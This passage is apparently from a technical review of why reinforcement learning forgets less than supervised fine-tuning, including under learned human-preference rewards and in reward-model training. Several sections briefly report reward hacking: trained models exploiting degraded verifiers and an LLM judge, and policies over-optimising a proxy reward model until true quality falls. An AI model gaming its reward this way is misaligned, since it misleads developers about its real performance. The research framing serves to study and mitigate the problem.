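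Suppose a model gives four answers to a question, and B and D are correct.

| Answer | Starting model | Reweighted | SFT on D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 0.30 | 0.857 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| D (correct) | 0.05 | 0.143 | 1 |

The correct answers, B (0.30) and D (0.05), start with a total probability of 0.35. Reweighting divides each by 0.35, so B stays six times as likely as D. The distance KL(new || old) is −ln 0.35 = 1.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the SFT examples always give D, the distance is −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats. Both models now always answer the question correctly, but the second has moved almost three times as far from the old model. SFT on B alone would move it only 1.20 nats, so the distance depends on how unlikely the chosen answer was to begin with.

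The theorem assumes that each fitting step is exact, or that the errors add up to a finite total. Ordinary gradient steps don't meet this condition. With one adjustable score per answer, each exact policy-gradient step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so B's lead over D grows. The final policy would lie between 1.05 and 1.20 nats from the start, still much closer than 3.00. The proof also requires the family of possible policies to have a particular geometry, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally lack it. A learned reward adds another difficulty, because graded scores don't define a set of perfectly correct answers.

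The theorem minimises the reverse KL, KL(π || π_0), but the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was the forward KL, KL(π_0 || π). In the example, the forward KL is infinite for both trained models, because each gives zero probability to answers that the starting model sometimes gave. If each model instead keeps 1% of its probability on those answers, split in their original proportions, the forward KL is 2.35 nats after reweighting and 4.18 after SFT on D. Reweighting gives the lower KL in both directions here, and both directions predicted forgetting well in the toy task, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

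The theorem also doesn't explain why changing a model's outputs on new-task prompts should harm its old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism for this, but they found that training steps with a larger KL change on digits tended to point more in the direction that made the network worse at classifying clothing.

### Old and new behaviour as separate peaks

Chen and colleagues begin with a puzzle about the direction of the KL. The RLHF objective with a KL penalty can be rewritten as

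−β · KL(π(· | x) || π*(· | x)) + a constant

where π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). RL therefore minimises a reverse KL to an ideal policy π*, while SFT minimises a forward KL from its examples. Reverse KL has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution and ignoring others, and forward KL for covering them all. On that reasoning, RL should forget more.

Chen and colleagues simulated both objectives with bell curves on a line. The target had an old peak at −3 with 75% of the probability and a new peak at 3.5 with the other 25%. They measured how much the policy overlapped with each peak, on a scale from 0 to 1.

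In the first simulation, the policy was a single bell curve that started near the old peak. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, the policy had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. Reverse KL caused more forgetting, as is usually expected, because a single curve has to leave the old peak to reach the new one.

They then gave the policy two bell curves, one near the old peak and another at 0.5, part of the way to the new peak, and the result reversed. Reverse KL moved the second curve onto the new peak and left the first almost unchanged, while forward KL moved probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Lowering the learning rate didn't help, because forward KL then failed to reach the new peak.

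Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the policy with two curves, because it already has many separate kinds of behaviour. But even in the simulation, when they placed the second curve further from the new peak, training with reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. By analogy, RL should preserve old abilities best when the model can already do some of the new task.

The simulated comparison is somewhat uneven because the forward-KL runs drew data only from the new peak, while the reverse-KL target appears to have included the old one. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, whose theory builds on these simulations. In RLHF, the ideal policy includes the old peak only because of the KL penalty, so it matters whether RL still forgets less without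 it.

### Skipped updates, style and circuits

Lai and colleagues propose that RL forgets less because it skips some prompts. If all of GRPO's sampled responses to a prompt score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward part of the update. This happens both when the model has mastered a prompt and when it fails every time. SFT pushes the model towards the example in either case. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2025 version of the paper credited a particular way of estimating advantages. The June 2026 version makes the broader claim that selective updates reduce forgetting, which Lai and colleagues call empirically motivated but unproven.

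To support this claim, Lai and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the starting model ever solved them. Training on solvable prompts was stable, while training on unsolved ones first raised accuracy and then lowered it. But this measures learning, not the loss of older skills. It's also odd that the unsolved prompts made the model worse, since a prompt has zero advantage when all its answers get the same reward. One possible reason is that a tenth of the reward depended on format. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when every answer is wrong, small differences in format can produce full-sized updates.

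A more direct test removed the unsolved prompts before training. If those prompts caused much of the forgetting, removing them should have reduced it. Instead, the average loss across the seven tasks rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although this was again a single run with about half the data.

Liang and colleagues study whether the style of correct examples can cause forgetting on its own. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one of them. SFT trains the model to copy this preference, while a reward for correctness gives all three the same score.

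In their mathematical model, each task has two possible meanings, such as yes and no, and each meaning has M possible wordings. A wording's score is the sum of a meaning part, which it shares with the other wordings of that meaning, and a style part of its own. The model outputs the wording with the highest score. If it starts without style preferences, an average SFT step changes the style weights of wording a by

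(η/2) · (ρ(a) − 1/M) · μ

plus a component along the direction that determines the correct meaning. Here η is the learning rate, ρ(a) is how often the teacher uses this wording when its meaning is correct, and μ is the average prompt of the new task, written as a vector. With two wordings, one of which the teacher uses 90% of the time, the change for the favoured wording is 0.2 · η · μ. Its score then rises on every prompt that points in a similar direction to μ. Some of those prompts belong to the old task and need the opposite answer, and the favoured wording can win there although it's wrong.

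Liang and colleagues prove that this can make SFT forget a perfectly learned task over a limited period of training, while RL with exact gradients makes no errors. The result requires that the teacher's strongest preference be stronger for one meaning than the other, and that μ not be zero. The average gap disappears if the teacher uses all wordings equally, and SFT eventually recovers if the steps are small enough. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations of this small model. RL's lack of errors also depends on starting without style preferences, but real language models start with them. If one correct wording is already more likely than another, RL strengthens it, just as it increases B's lead over D.

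This account suggests another possible explanation for the low forgetting in the oracle test. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the ParityMNIST network on labels spread evenly over the correct digits, so the nearest correct labels were also spread almost evenly. The oracle examples were therefore both close to the starting network and nearly free of style preferences, and either property could explain the result. Repeating the test with a network that began with strong preferences would distinguish between the two explanations.

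Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied the attention heads of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. These heads move information between positions in a text. For each chemistry question, they made an altered copy, for example with the answer options swapped, and fed some heads the activity from the copy. They searched for a small set of heads, called a circuit, that was enough to change the answer. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads. About 68% of these remained in the circuit after RL, compared with 52% after SFT.

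The RL model also kept more of its old abilities, even though its outputs had a larger KL from the starting model. This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, but their proposed predictor uses the KL on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe measuring it on the old tasks. They also started RL from the SFT model, so their results concern RL used after SFT rather than instead of it. And because the circuit came from chemistry questions, the surviving heads may have little to do with the abilities the model kept.

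### Experiments that separate the explanations

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own current responses (on-policy data), lowers the probability of wrong ones, and often includes a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of the first two differences. GRPO uses on-policy data and lowers the probability of wrong answers. The simpler 1–0 Reinforce also uses on-policy data but trains only on correct answers. SFT and SimPO both use fixed data, but SimPO also trains against wrong answers from another model. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT, so on-policy data mattered more than training against wrong answers.

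The KL penalty can protect some abilities, but it isn't the main reason RL forgets less, because removing it usually made little difference. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with β at 0.05 and at zero, and found similar gains and drops except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Lai and colleagues got similar average accuracy on their seven tasks without the penalty (59.5) and with it (60.0). But without it, training became unstable, and they had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times. The model trained without the penalty also did much worse on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. When asked to reason first, it scored 74.2, compared with 86.6 before training and 88.5 with the penalty.

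Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, an older method that uses the raw reward without subtracting the group's mean. On MMLU, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 8.6 points with no average loss elsewhere, while SFT gained 11.1 points and lost 38.5 elsewhere. Unlike GRPO, REINFORCE still updates on prompts where every response is correct, so skipping mastered prompts can't be essential to low forgetting. REINFORCE also forgot little on Countdown, but that result is less informative because it gained only 7.5 points, compared with GRPO's 60.4.

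On-policy data doesn't guarantee retention either. ReMax, another RL method that Lai and colleagues tested, also trains on responses from the current model. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5 to 35.4 with prompts for reasoning, although it rose from 40.0 to 41.0 with prompts for a direct answer.

Results from a variant of supervised fine-tuning called Self-SFT are evidence against several of the explanations. Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained the model on them for two epochs. This removed prompts that the model never solved and kept the examples in its own style, but neither was enough to prevent forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning MMLU this way, compared with 0.3 points with GRPO.

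The result is also hard to reconcile with the nearest-policy theorem. Correct samples from the starting model follow exactly the reweighted distribution q_t from the first step, so fitting them should keep the model close to where it started. But the forward KL reached 39.3 for Self-SFT and only 4.1 for GRPO. A likely reason is that five responses are a tiny sample of what the model could write, and repeated training on them teaches it those particular texts. A small, fixed sample may not keep a model close to its starting point, even if the sample comes from a nearby distribution.

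Chen and colleagues largely solved the problem with Iterative-SFT, which generates new responses from the current model at the start of each epoch and trains on the correct ones. In tests of two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's examples, with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run produced only slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Iterative-SFT is a repeated form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so in RLHF a reward model could replace the correctness check.

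## Does reinforcement learning still forget less when the reward is learned from human preferences?

Chen et al., Shenfeld et al. and Rojas Nunez et al. all rewarded language models for correct answers, so their comparisons don't show whether RL also forgets less in RLHF. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model that imitates human judges, which changes several of the conditions behind RL's advantage.

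A limited search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no direct comparison of forgetting under SFT and under RL with a learned preference reward. Such a study would train the same model separately with each method on the same prompts, then compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task.

### Indirect evidence

The InstructGPT and CapTrack results support opposite answers. In InstructGPT, plain PPO scored below the SFT model on several benchmarks, but it started from a model already trained with SFT, so the performance losses from PPO and SFT partly overlap. In CapTrack, DPO caused less forgetting than SFT, but DPO uses neither a reward model nor fresh samples.

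The closest comparison comes from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen models to predict what happens after an action, for example what an agent sees when it walks to a side table. A separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors, compared each prediction with the real outcome. The reward was 1 if the two were similar enough and 0 otherwise. The SFT version learned to reproduce the real outcomes word for word from the same data. These are the changes on older benchmarks, in percentage points:

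| Benchmark | SFT, household tasks | RL, household tasks | SFT, customer service | RL, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | −10.10 | −2.38 | −0.73 | −0.33 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −2.95 | −2.02 | −2.39 | −1.10 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | −3.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | −1.21 | −0.38 | −0.60 | −0.45 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | −7.58 | −4.05 | −2.02 | −1.01 |
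| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −3.85 | −2.75 | −2.20 | 0.00 |

RL forgot less almost everywhere, so its advantage doesn't depend on an exact check. However, RL learned the household tasks better, raising success from 13.0% to 32.6%, while SFT lowered it to 2.8%. The RL model also reasoned before each prediction, while the SFT training data contained no reasoning. The reward came from a learned model, but that model measured similarity of meaning rather than human preference, and the threshold turned its score into a yes or no.

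### Binary and graded rewards

A binary reward provides no signal for further change once every response is correct. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which used policies with 4 billion parameters, rewards that checked only the outcome reached this point within a few steps, leaving little training signal. A reward model gives graded scores, so even among good answers, one usually scores higher than the others.

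Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective is proportional to π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π_0 is both the starting model and the reference policy. The last column gives the reverse KL, KL(new || old).

| Policy | A | B | C | Distance from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
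| Starting model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Graded reward, β = 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.25 |
| Graded reward, β = 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.967 | 2.79 |
| Graded reward, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Nearest policy that always scores at least 1 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 1.20 |

If any score of at least 1 counts as correct, the nearest perfect policy is only 1.20 nats from the old one. It removes A and leaves B five times as likely as C. The graded reward with β = 0.2 moves the policy more than twice as far, and most of the extra movement comes from replacing B with C. A binary reward with the same β would move it 1.11 nats. The forward KL, KL(old || new), is also larger for the graded reward, at 5.3 nats compared with 2.3 for the binary one.

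The preference behind this shift may be quite weak. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead means that people choose C over B about 73% of the time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimum for a pair of answers as

log(π*(C)/π*(B)) = log(π_ref(C)/π_ref(B)) + (r(C) − r(B))/β

where π* is the optimal policy. With β = 0.2, the one-point lead adds 5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 148. C starts at a fifth of B's probability and ends about 30 times as likely. A policy that only reproduced the human judgments would give C 73% of the probability it shares with B, not 97%.

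A graded reward doesn't always move the policy further, though. At β = 1, the distance is only 0.25 nats, but the model learns little, and A is still the most likely answer even though the reward model ranks it last. Yang and colleagues show that the penalty preserves a bad preference whenever the starting model's log-odds against the better answer exceed the reward difference divided by β. For A and B, the log-odds are 1.03 and the reward difference is 1. Low forgetting at this setting would be weak evidence that RLHF forgets less than SFT, because SFT also forgets little when it learns little.

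The scale of the scores matters as much as β, because doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Two projects with the same β can therefore end up at very different distances from their starting models. Real runs also stop before they reach the optimum, so the number of training steps limits how far the model moves.

### Errors in the reward model

So far the example assumes that C really is better. Suppose instead that two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them a point higher. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy gives that answer 99.3% of the probability and moves 0.65 nats from the starting policy. None of that movement improves the answers.

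Best-of-n sampling shows this more generally. The policy generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two answers tie, an answer that scores higher than a share u of the policy's answers becomes n · u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers gives

KL(best-of-n || old) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

When answers can tie or repeat, this value is an upper bound. It is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, so a reward model that assigns every answer a fixed random score moves the policy just as far as a perfect one.

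Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the cost of such errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the judge, trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, they fitted the gold score with

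d · (a − b · d), where d = √KL(new || old)

and a and b are constants for each reward model. The peak comes at d = a/(2b), and the gain disappears at twice that value, or four times the KL. The RL curve had a similar form, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak.

Beyond the peak, the policy moves further from its starting model while its answers get worse. If forgetting grows with that distance, over-optimisation should worsen the trade-off between learning and forgetting. But this remains an inference, because Gao and colleagues measured answer quality on the training task, not the loss of old abilities.

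Over-optimisation remains a problem, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives it as a reason to replace reward models with programmatic checks where possible. Those checks can fail too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* covers seven kinds of degraded verifier, such as one that applies an outdated policy, and the models being trained exploited such weaknesses. A reward's accuracy and whether it stops rising may matter more than whether it comes from a person or a program.

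*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports runs in which a language model judge replaced the embedding comparison and sometimes rewarded answers that exploited it. Success at the household tasks was 14.5% with a yes-or-no judge and 3.6% with one that gave partial credit, compared with 32.6% for the embedding reward. In customer service, the partial-credit judge did better, at 33.7% compared with 31.3% for the yes-or-no judge. A threshold can make a weak judge harder to exploit, but evidently not always. The researchers compared forgetting only for the embedding reward, so these runs can't show whether training with the exploited judge also damaged old abilities.

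Some newer methods make the reward harder to exploit and drop the KL penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, alternate between picking the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt and adjusting the reward model to lower those answers' scores relative to a reference policy's answers. The reward model must still fit the human comparisons, so an answer can keep a high score only if the comparisons support it. On the TL;DR summarisation dataset, best-of-n with the adjusted reward model beat human summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary one. They also ran PPO on the adjusted reward without a KL penalty and got a good summariser that was far from the starting distribution.

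*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also omits the penalty. Its method penalises large gradients instead, on the theory that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where small changes have a large effect. In one run with a language model as judge, the gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed.

The KL penalty has helped both to maintain answer quality and to preserve old abilities. A better reward model may make it unnecessary for answer quality, but these results don't show that old abilities survive without it. Xu and colleagues tested their method on summaries and film reviews, and a policy could do well on both even if it had lost other abilities, such as writing in French.

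### Does a small KL mean little forgetting?

The link Shenfeld and colleagues proposed between forgetting and KL on the new task would be useful in RLHF, where developers usually track the KL anyway. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the link without RL, on models that learned new facts from documents. One set of documents, KUP, contained invented news that contradicted what the models had already learned, and the other, BioASQ, contained biomedical texts. A positive correlation means that models further from their starting point forgot more.

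| Model and documents | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is calculated from only six trained models, so it would need to be larger than about 0.81 in either direction to pass the usual 5% significance test. None of them is. The models also forgot less on BioASQ, which leaves less variation to explain. The negative values are therefore weak evidence that the link reverses, but they show that developers can't rely on it for a handful of models.

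In the small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two trained models were almost equally far from the starting model (0.01093 and 0.01092) but kept 82.6% and 95.2% of their old performance, respectively. The experiment measured distance with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of generated responses, so the result doesn't directly test KL. But it suggests that a single measure of how much a model changed can fail to show which behaviour changed.

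A bound in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper about RL's forgetting on a benchmark called MRCL, helps explain why the link can fail. If the old task's reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most

√(KL(old || new)/2)

where the KL averages log(π_old(y | x)/π_new(y | x)) over the old model's responses to old-task prompts. A KL of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 points, while at 2 nats the bound allows a total loss. The guarantee needs the KL on the old prompts. A small KL on the RLHF prompts guarantees nothing about old tasks, and only experiments can show how well one predicts the other.

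*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that helpfulness and safety scores fell as fine-tuning after RLHF moved models further from where they began. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at a KL of about 0.3 per token. Larger models held up better. This suggests that the distance a model moves in later training affects how much it keeps of what RLHF taught it, but the result doesn't measure how much RLHF itself damages earlier abilities.

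### Is on-policy data enough?

Chen and colleagues concluded that RL forgets less mainly because it trains on responses from the current policy. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried a rough version of this idea by having the starting model reword each document before training on it. They compared that with plain fine-tuning on the documents and with their own method, a form of context distillation.

In their method, a frozen copy of the model reads the start of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model being trained predicts the same sentence without seeing the start. Training minimises the forward KL

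average over sentences s of KL(p_old(s | earlier sentences) || p_new(s))

so the model has to store what the earlier sentences contained. These are the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B on KUP. For the last two rows, the researchers chose the learning rate that taught the most while losing no more than about 5 points on any of the three old abilities.

| Training | New facts | Instruction following | Maths | Code |
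|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own rewordings | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 | 71.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning, rate chosen for retention | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Context distillation, rate chosen for retention | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

The rewordings barely helped. The starting model generated them once, before training, so this result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a fixed sample isn't enough. Context distillation learned the most and forgot little, although it used no generated text. Matching the old model's full probability distribution may protect old behaviour in much the same way as fresh samples do.

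The fourth row also weakens the case against SFT. A different learning rate recovered about 21 points in maths while losing under 5 points in new facts. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that SFT forgot far less than earlier papers had reported when it was tuned for both the new task and retention. Chen and colleagues tried a lower rate when they trained models on the models' own starting responses. Those runs forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, though the researchers compared only two rates. Some of the gap between SFT and RL probably comes from tuning SFT for the new task alone, so a fair test of RLHF would have to tune both methods for retention.

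Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a clearer failure in *Denser ≠ Better*, using data that really was on-policy. They studied self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the model answers a prompt and a copy of the model, acting as teacher, reads the answer along with extra help such as feedback or a worked solution. The teacher gives a probability distribution for every token, and training moves the model's distribution towards the teacher's. Wang and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO as the model learned maths, science, tool use and programming in turn.

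With a frozen teacher, SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first. Its score on AIME, a maths competition, rose from 32.7 to 56.4 after the maths stage, compared with 44.7 for GRPO. But by the end of the sequence its AIME score had fallen to 34.4, and its tool-use score had fallen to 9.9, compared with 48.9 before any training. When the teacher moved 5% of the way toward the model at each step, performance fell to nearly zero after the third stage. GRPO ended above the starting model in every category.

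Both methods trained on the model's own answers, so on-policy data can't be enough by itself. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the teacher signal, because any mistake or odd habit in it affects every token, and a teacher that copies the model can feed the same mistake back to it. In runs trained only on maths, the model averaged 71.8 over five benchmarks with a teacher updated only every ten steps, and 65.3 with a matched teacher updated at every step.

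RLHF shares features with both GRPO and SDPO. Its reward model usually gives one score per response, as in GRPO, and stays fixed during a round of training. But the reward model is imperfect and the policy can learn its errors, which is closer to SDPO.

### Which explanations should carry over?

On-policy sampling should still limit forgetting in RLHF. In the three-answer example, a reward of 2 for C has an effect only because the model already gives C 5% of the time. If C had a probability of one in a million, a short run would almost certainly never sample it, however high its reward. This limit applies to any reward, but it weakens as training continues, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely to be sampled and reinforced again.

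The theorem about the nearest correct policy doesn't apply to graded scores, because they don't define a set of correct answers at which training could stop. The idea that RL protects old abilities by making no updates on mastered prompts also fails for most graded rewards. If GRPO samples two answers that score 1.9 and 2.0, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1, so the policy still gets full-sized updates on prompts it already answers well.

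Liang and colleagues' explanation that SFT causes forgetting because it copies a teacher's style may also apply to RLHF. A reward model favors some styles over others; InstructGPT's, for example, is suspected of favoring hedged answers. RLHF would then push the model toward a particular style, much as SFT does, although nobody appears to have measured whether this causes forgetting.

The KL penalty probably matters more with a reward learned from human preferences than it did in the experiments with verifiable rewards. Removing it usually made little difference in those experiments, but they used a binary reward, which has a natural stopping point even without the penalty. In the three-answer example, the policy moves 0.25 nats with the penalty and 3 nats without it.

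A fairly small experiment could test much of this. Researchers could take maths problems with known answers, train a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and run GRPO three times: once with the reward model's score, once with that score converted to pass or fail at a threshold, and once with an exact check of the answer. Comparing how well these models and a well-tuned SFT model retain old abilities at equal maths accuracy would show whether graded scores or errors in the reward cause extra forgetting. Repeating the runs with human preferences would show how much the source of the comparisons matters.

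## What can a reward model forget, and how can it be protected?

Training the reward model is the part of RLHF that most resembles supervised fine-tuning. Developers have a fixed set of labelled comparisons, and the model learns to reproduce the labels. Replay, distillation and weight penalties therefore need fewer changes here than for the policy. The main difference is that a reward model outputs scores, which matter only for comparing responses to the same prompt. Methods to prevent forgetting should protect the ranking of those responses and the gaps between their scores.

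All the evidence below concerns learned rewards, although other models often stood in for human labelers.

### Features, rankings and coverage

A reward model can lose the language features it inherited from the base model, the rankings it learned from earlier comparisons, or its accuracy on the kinds of responses the policy no longer produces.

The features are the numbers in the hidden layers that represent a text. Developers usually keep these layers and add a scoring layer with random weights. If h holds the features of a response and w the weights of the new layer, the score is r = w · h. A training step on one comparison pushes the features of the preferred response by

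η · (1 − p) · w

and those of the rejected response by the same amount in the opposite direction. Here η is the learning rate and p is the probability the model gives to the labeler's choice. At the start w is random and p is near 0.5, so training shifts the features in an arbitrary direction just to get the comparisons right. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, argue that this distortion makes reward models less accurate on unfamiliar data. Features that few comparisons use, perhaps those for French grammar or arithmetic, have little to hold them in place. If they degrade, the scores for French or numerical answers become partly arbitrary, and the policy learns from noise on those prompts.

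A reward model can forget rankings it has learned when developers continue training it on new comparisons. Suppose labelers first preferred accurate answers to false ones, then compared only accurate answers and preferred the shorter ones. Training on the second set could teach the model to favour short answers and weaken its preference for accurate ones. The policy would then learn to answer briefly, whether or not the answer was true. Training the policy on its old prompts again wouldn't help, because the reward model would score the new answers wrongly.

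Poor coverage of old responses is harder to notice. Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses. For example, once the policy has stopped being rude, rude answers disappear from the data, and a reward model trained only on recent comparisons has no examples showing that they are bad. This does no harm while the policy stays polite, but if the policy samples a rude answer that happens to score well, training can bring the rudeness back. The problem can appear at once if developers restart the policy from the SFT model in each round, because the reward model then has to score unpolished responses from the first step.

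Testing for these losses requires held-out comparisons from every earlier round, including responses from earlier policies. Accuracy on these comparisons can miss a loss, because a score gap can shrink without changing the ranking. For example, if further training reduces an old pair's gap from 4 to 2, the gap's contribution to the log-odds of the optimal policy at β = 0.2 falls from 20 to 10. The developer can get the same optimum by halving β if every gap has halved, but if only some have, those preferences will have less influence on the policy than before.

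### The critic

PPO's critic can forget too, but there is little direct evidence on this. InstructGPT's critic began as a copy of the reward model, so it would inherit any damage to the reward model's features. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) started both the critic and the policy from the same SFT model, which avoids that damage but means the critic has to learn to predict rewards from scratch.

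Forgetting should do less harm in the critic than in the reward model, because the critic doesn't define the objective. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 2 on translation prompts where the policy averages 3. The advantage estimate for every translation is then one point too high. The policy can't make all its responses more likely at once, since their probabilities sum to 1, so these errors would cancel over enough samples. In practice, batches are small, so the errors add noise. PPO also usually mixes the critic's predictions for later tokens into the advantage, so errors in those predictions can bias the updates.

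Replacing the reward model can also leave the critic out of date. Reward scores have no natural zero, so a new reward model may rate every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than the old one did. A critic kept from the previous round would then predict scores that are too low, and all of those answers would seem better than expected until the critic learned the new scores. GRPO avoids this because it has no critic and subtracts the group's mean score, which removes any constant shift. REINFORCE++, which Wu describes as REINFORCE with some of PPO's techniques, also works without a critic.

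### Replaying comparisons

For a reward model, replay means adding old comparisons to the new ones:

loss = average over new pairs of −log sigmoid(d) + λ · average over old pairs of −log sigmoid(d)

where d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Developers need to store the prompt, both responses and the label. If they kept only the prompts, the current policy would answer them in its current style, and the old kinds of response would still be missing. They should also remove comparisons that contradict their current guidelines, or replay will preserve preferences they meant to change.

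Even a complete archive can lack comparisons between old and new answers. Suppose that for one prompt, labelers compared answers A and B in the first round and C and D in the second. The data constrain the difference in score between A and B and between C and D, but not between either old answer and either new one. Adding 5 points to the scores of both C and D would leave the loss unchanged. A neural network will generalize from other examples to score the two pairs relative to each other, but no label corrects the result if it is wrong. Labelers could fix this by comparing a few old answers directly with new ones.

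Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers keep or discard old comparisons. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for human labelers, picked the better answer. They then trained a much smaller reward model on those choices and optimised the policy against it with PPO. They compared three ways to assemble the training data:

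- use only the latest comparisons
- combine the comparisons from all rounds
- sample from all rounds, keeping the total constant

Combining everything gave by far the best policies, as scored by the larger reward model. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round.

The result supports keeping old comparisons, but part of the benefit probably came from having more data. By the fourth round, the combined set was four times as large as the latest one. The sampled set covered every round but was no larger than the latest one, and it did worse than the combined set. Wolf and colleagues also trained each reward model afresh from the same base, so their experiment shows what a reward model lacks when it never sees the old comparisons, which is a little different from what it forgets after learning them.

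Xu and colleagues continued training an existing language reward model and kept the loss on the original comparisons in the objective, which works as replay. But they used the same comparisons throughout and aimed to prevent over-optimisation, so their work doesn't show how well replay protects old rankings when a model is trained on new preferences.

### Distilling score gaps

If the old comparisons are gone but the old reward model is still available, it can supply the training targets. However, training the new model to reproduce the old scores penalizes changes that don't affect preferences, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. For example, if the old model gave two answers 1 and 3 and the new model gives them 6 and 8, the preference is identical, but matching raw scores would count an error of 5 on each.

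The distillation loss should match the gap instead:

average over pairs of ½ · (d_new − d_old)²

where d is now one answer's score minus the other's under each model. In the example both gaps are 2, so the loss is zero. With more than two answers per prompt, subtracting each model's average score for the prompt does the same job. Xu and colleagues worked with relative scores for the same reason when they trained their reward model, although they weren't distilling an old one.

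Another option is to match the probabilities, sigmoid(d_new) and sigmoid(d_old), but this is less sensitive to changes in large gaps. If a gap falls from 4 to 2, the probability only drops from 98% to 88%, although the policy's incentive has halved. The squared gap loss penalizes the full change, so it is better when the reward model will be used to train a policy.

Distillation needs pairs of responses but no human labels. Developers can sample the responses from saved versions of the policy, which brings the old styles back into the training data. But the new reward model also copies the old one's mistakes. If developers are retraining because the old model overrated long answers, they should exclude the pairs that teach this preference. To identify those pairs, they need new labels or at least some knowledge of where the old model failed.

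### The Fisher information of a comparison

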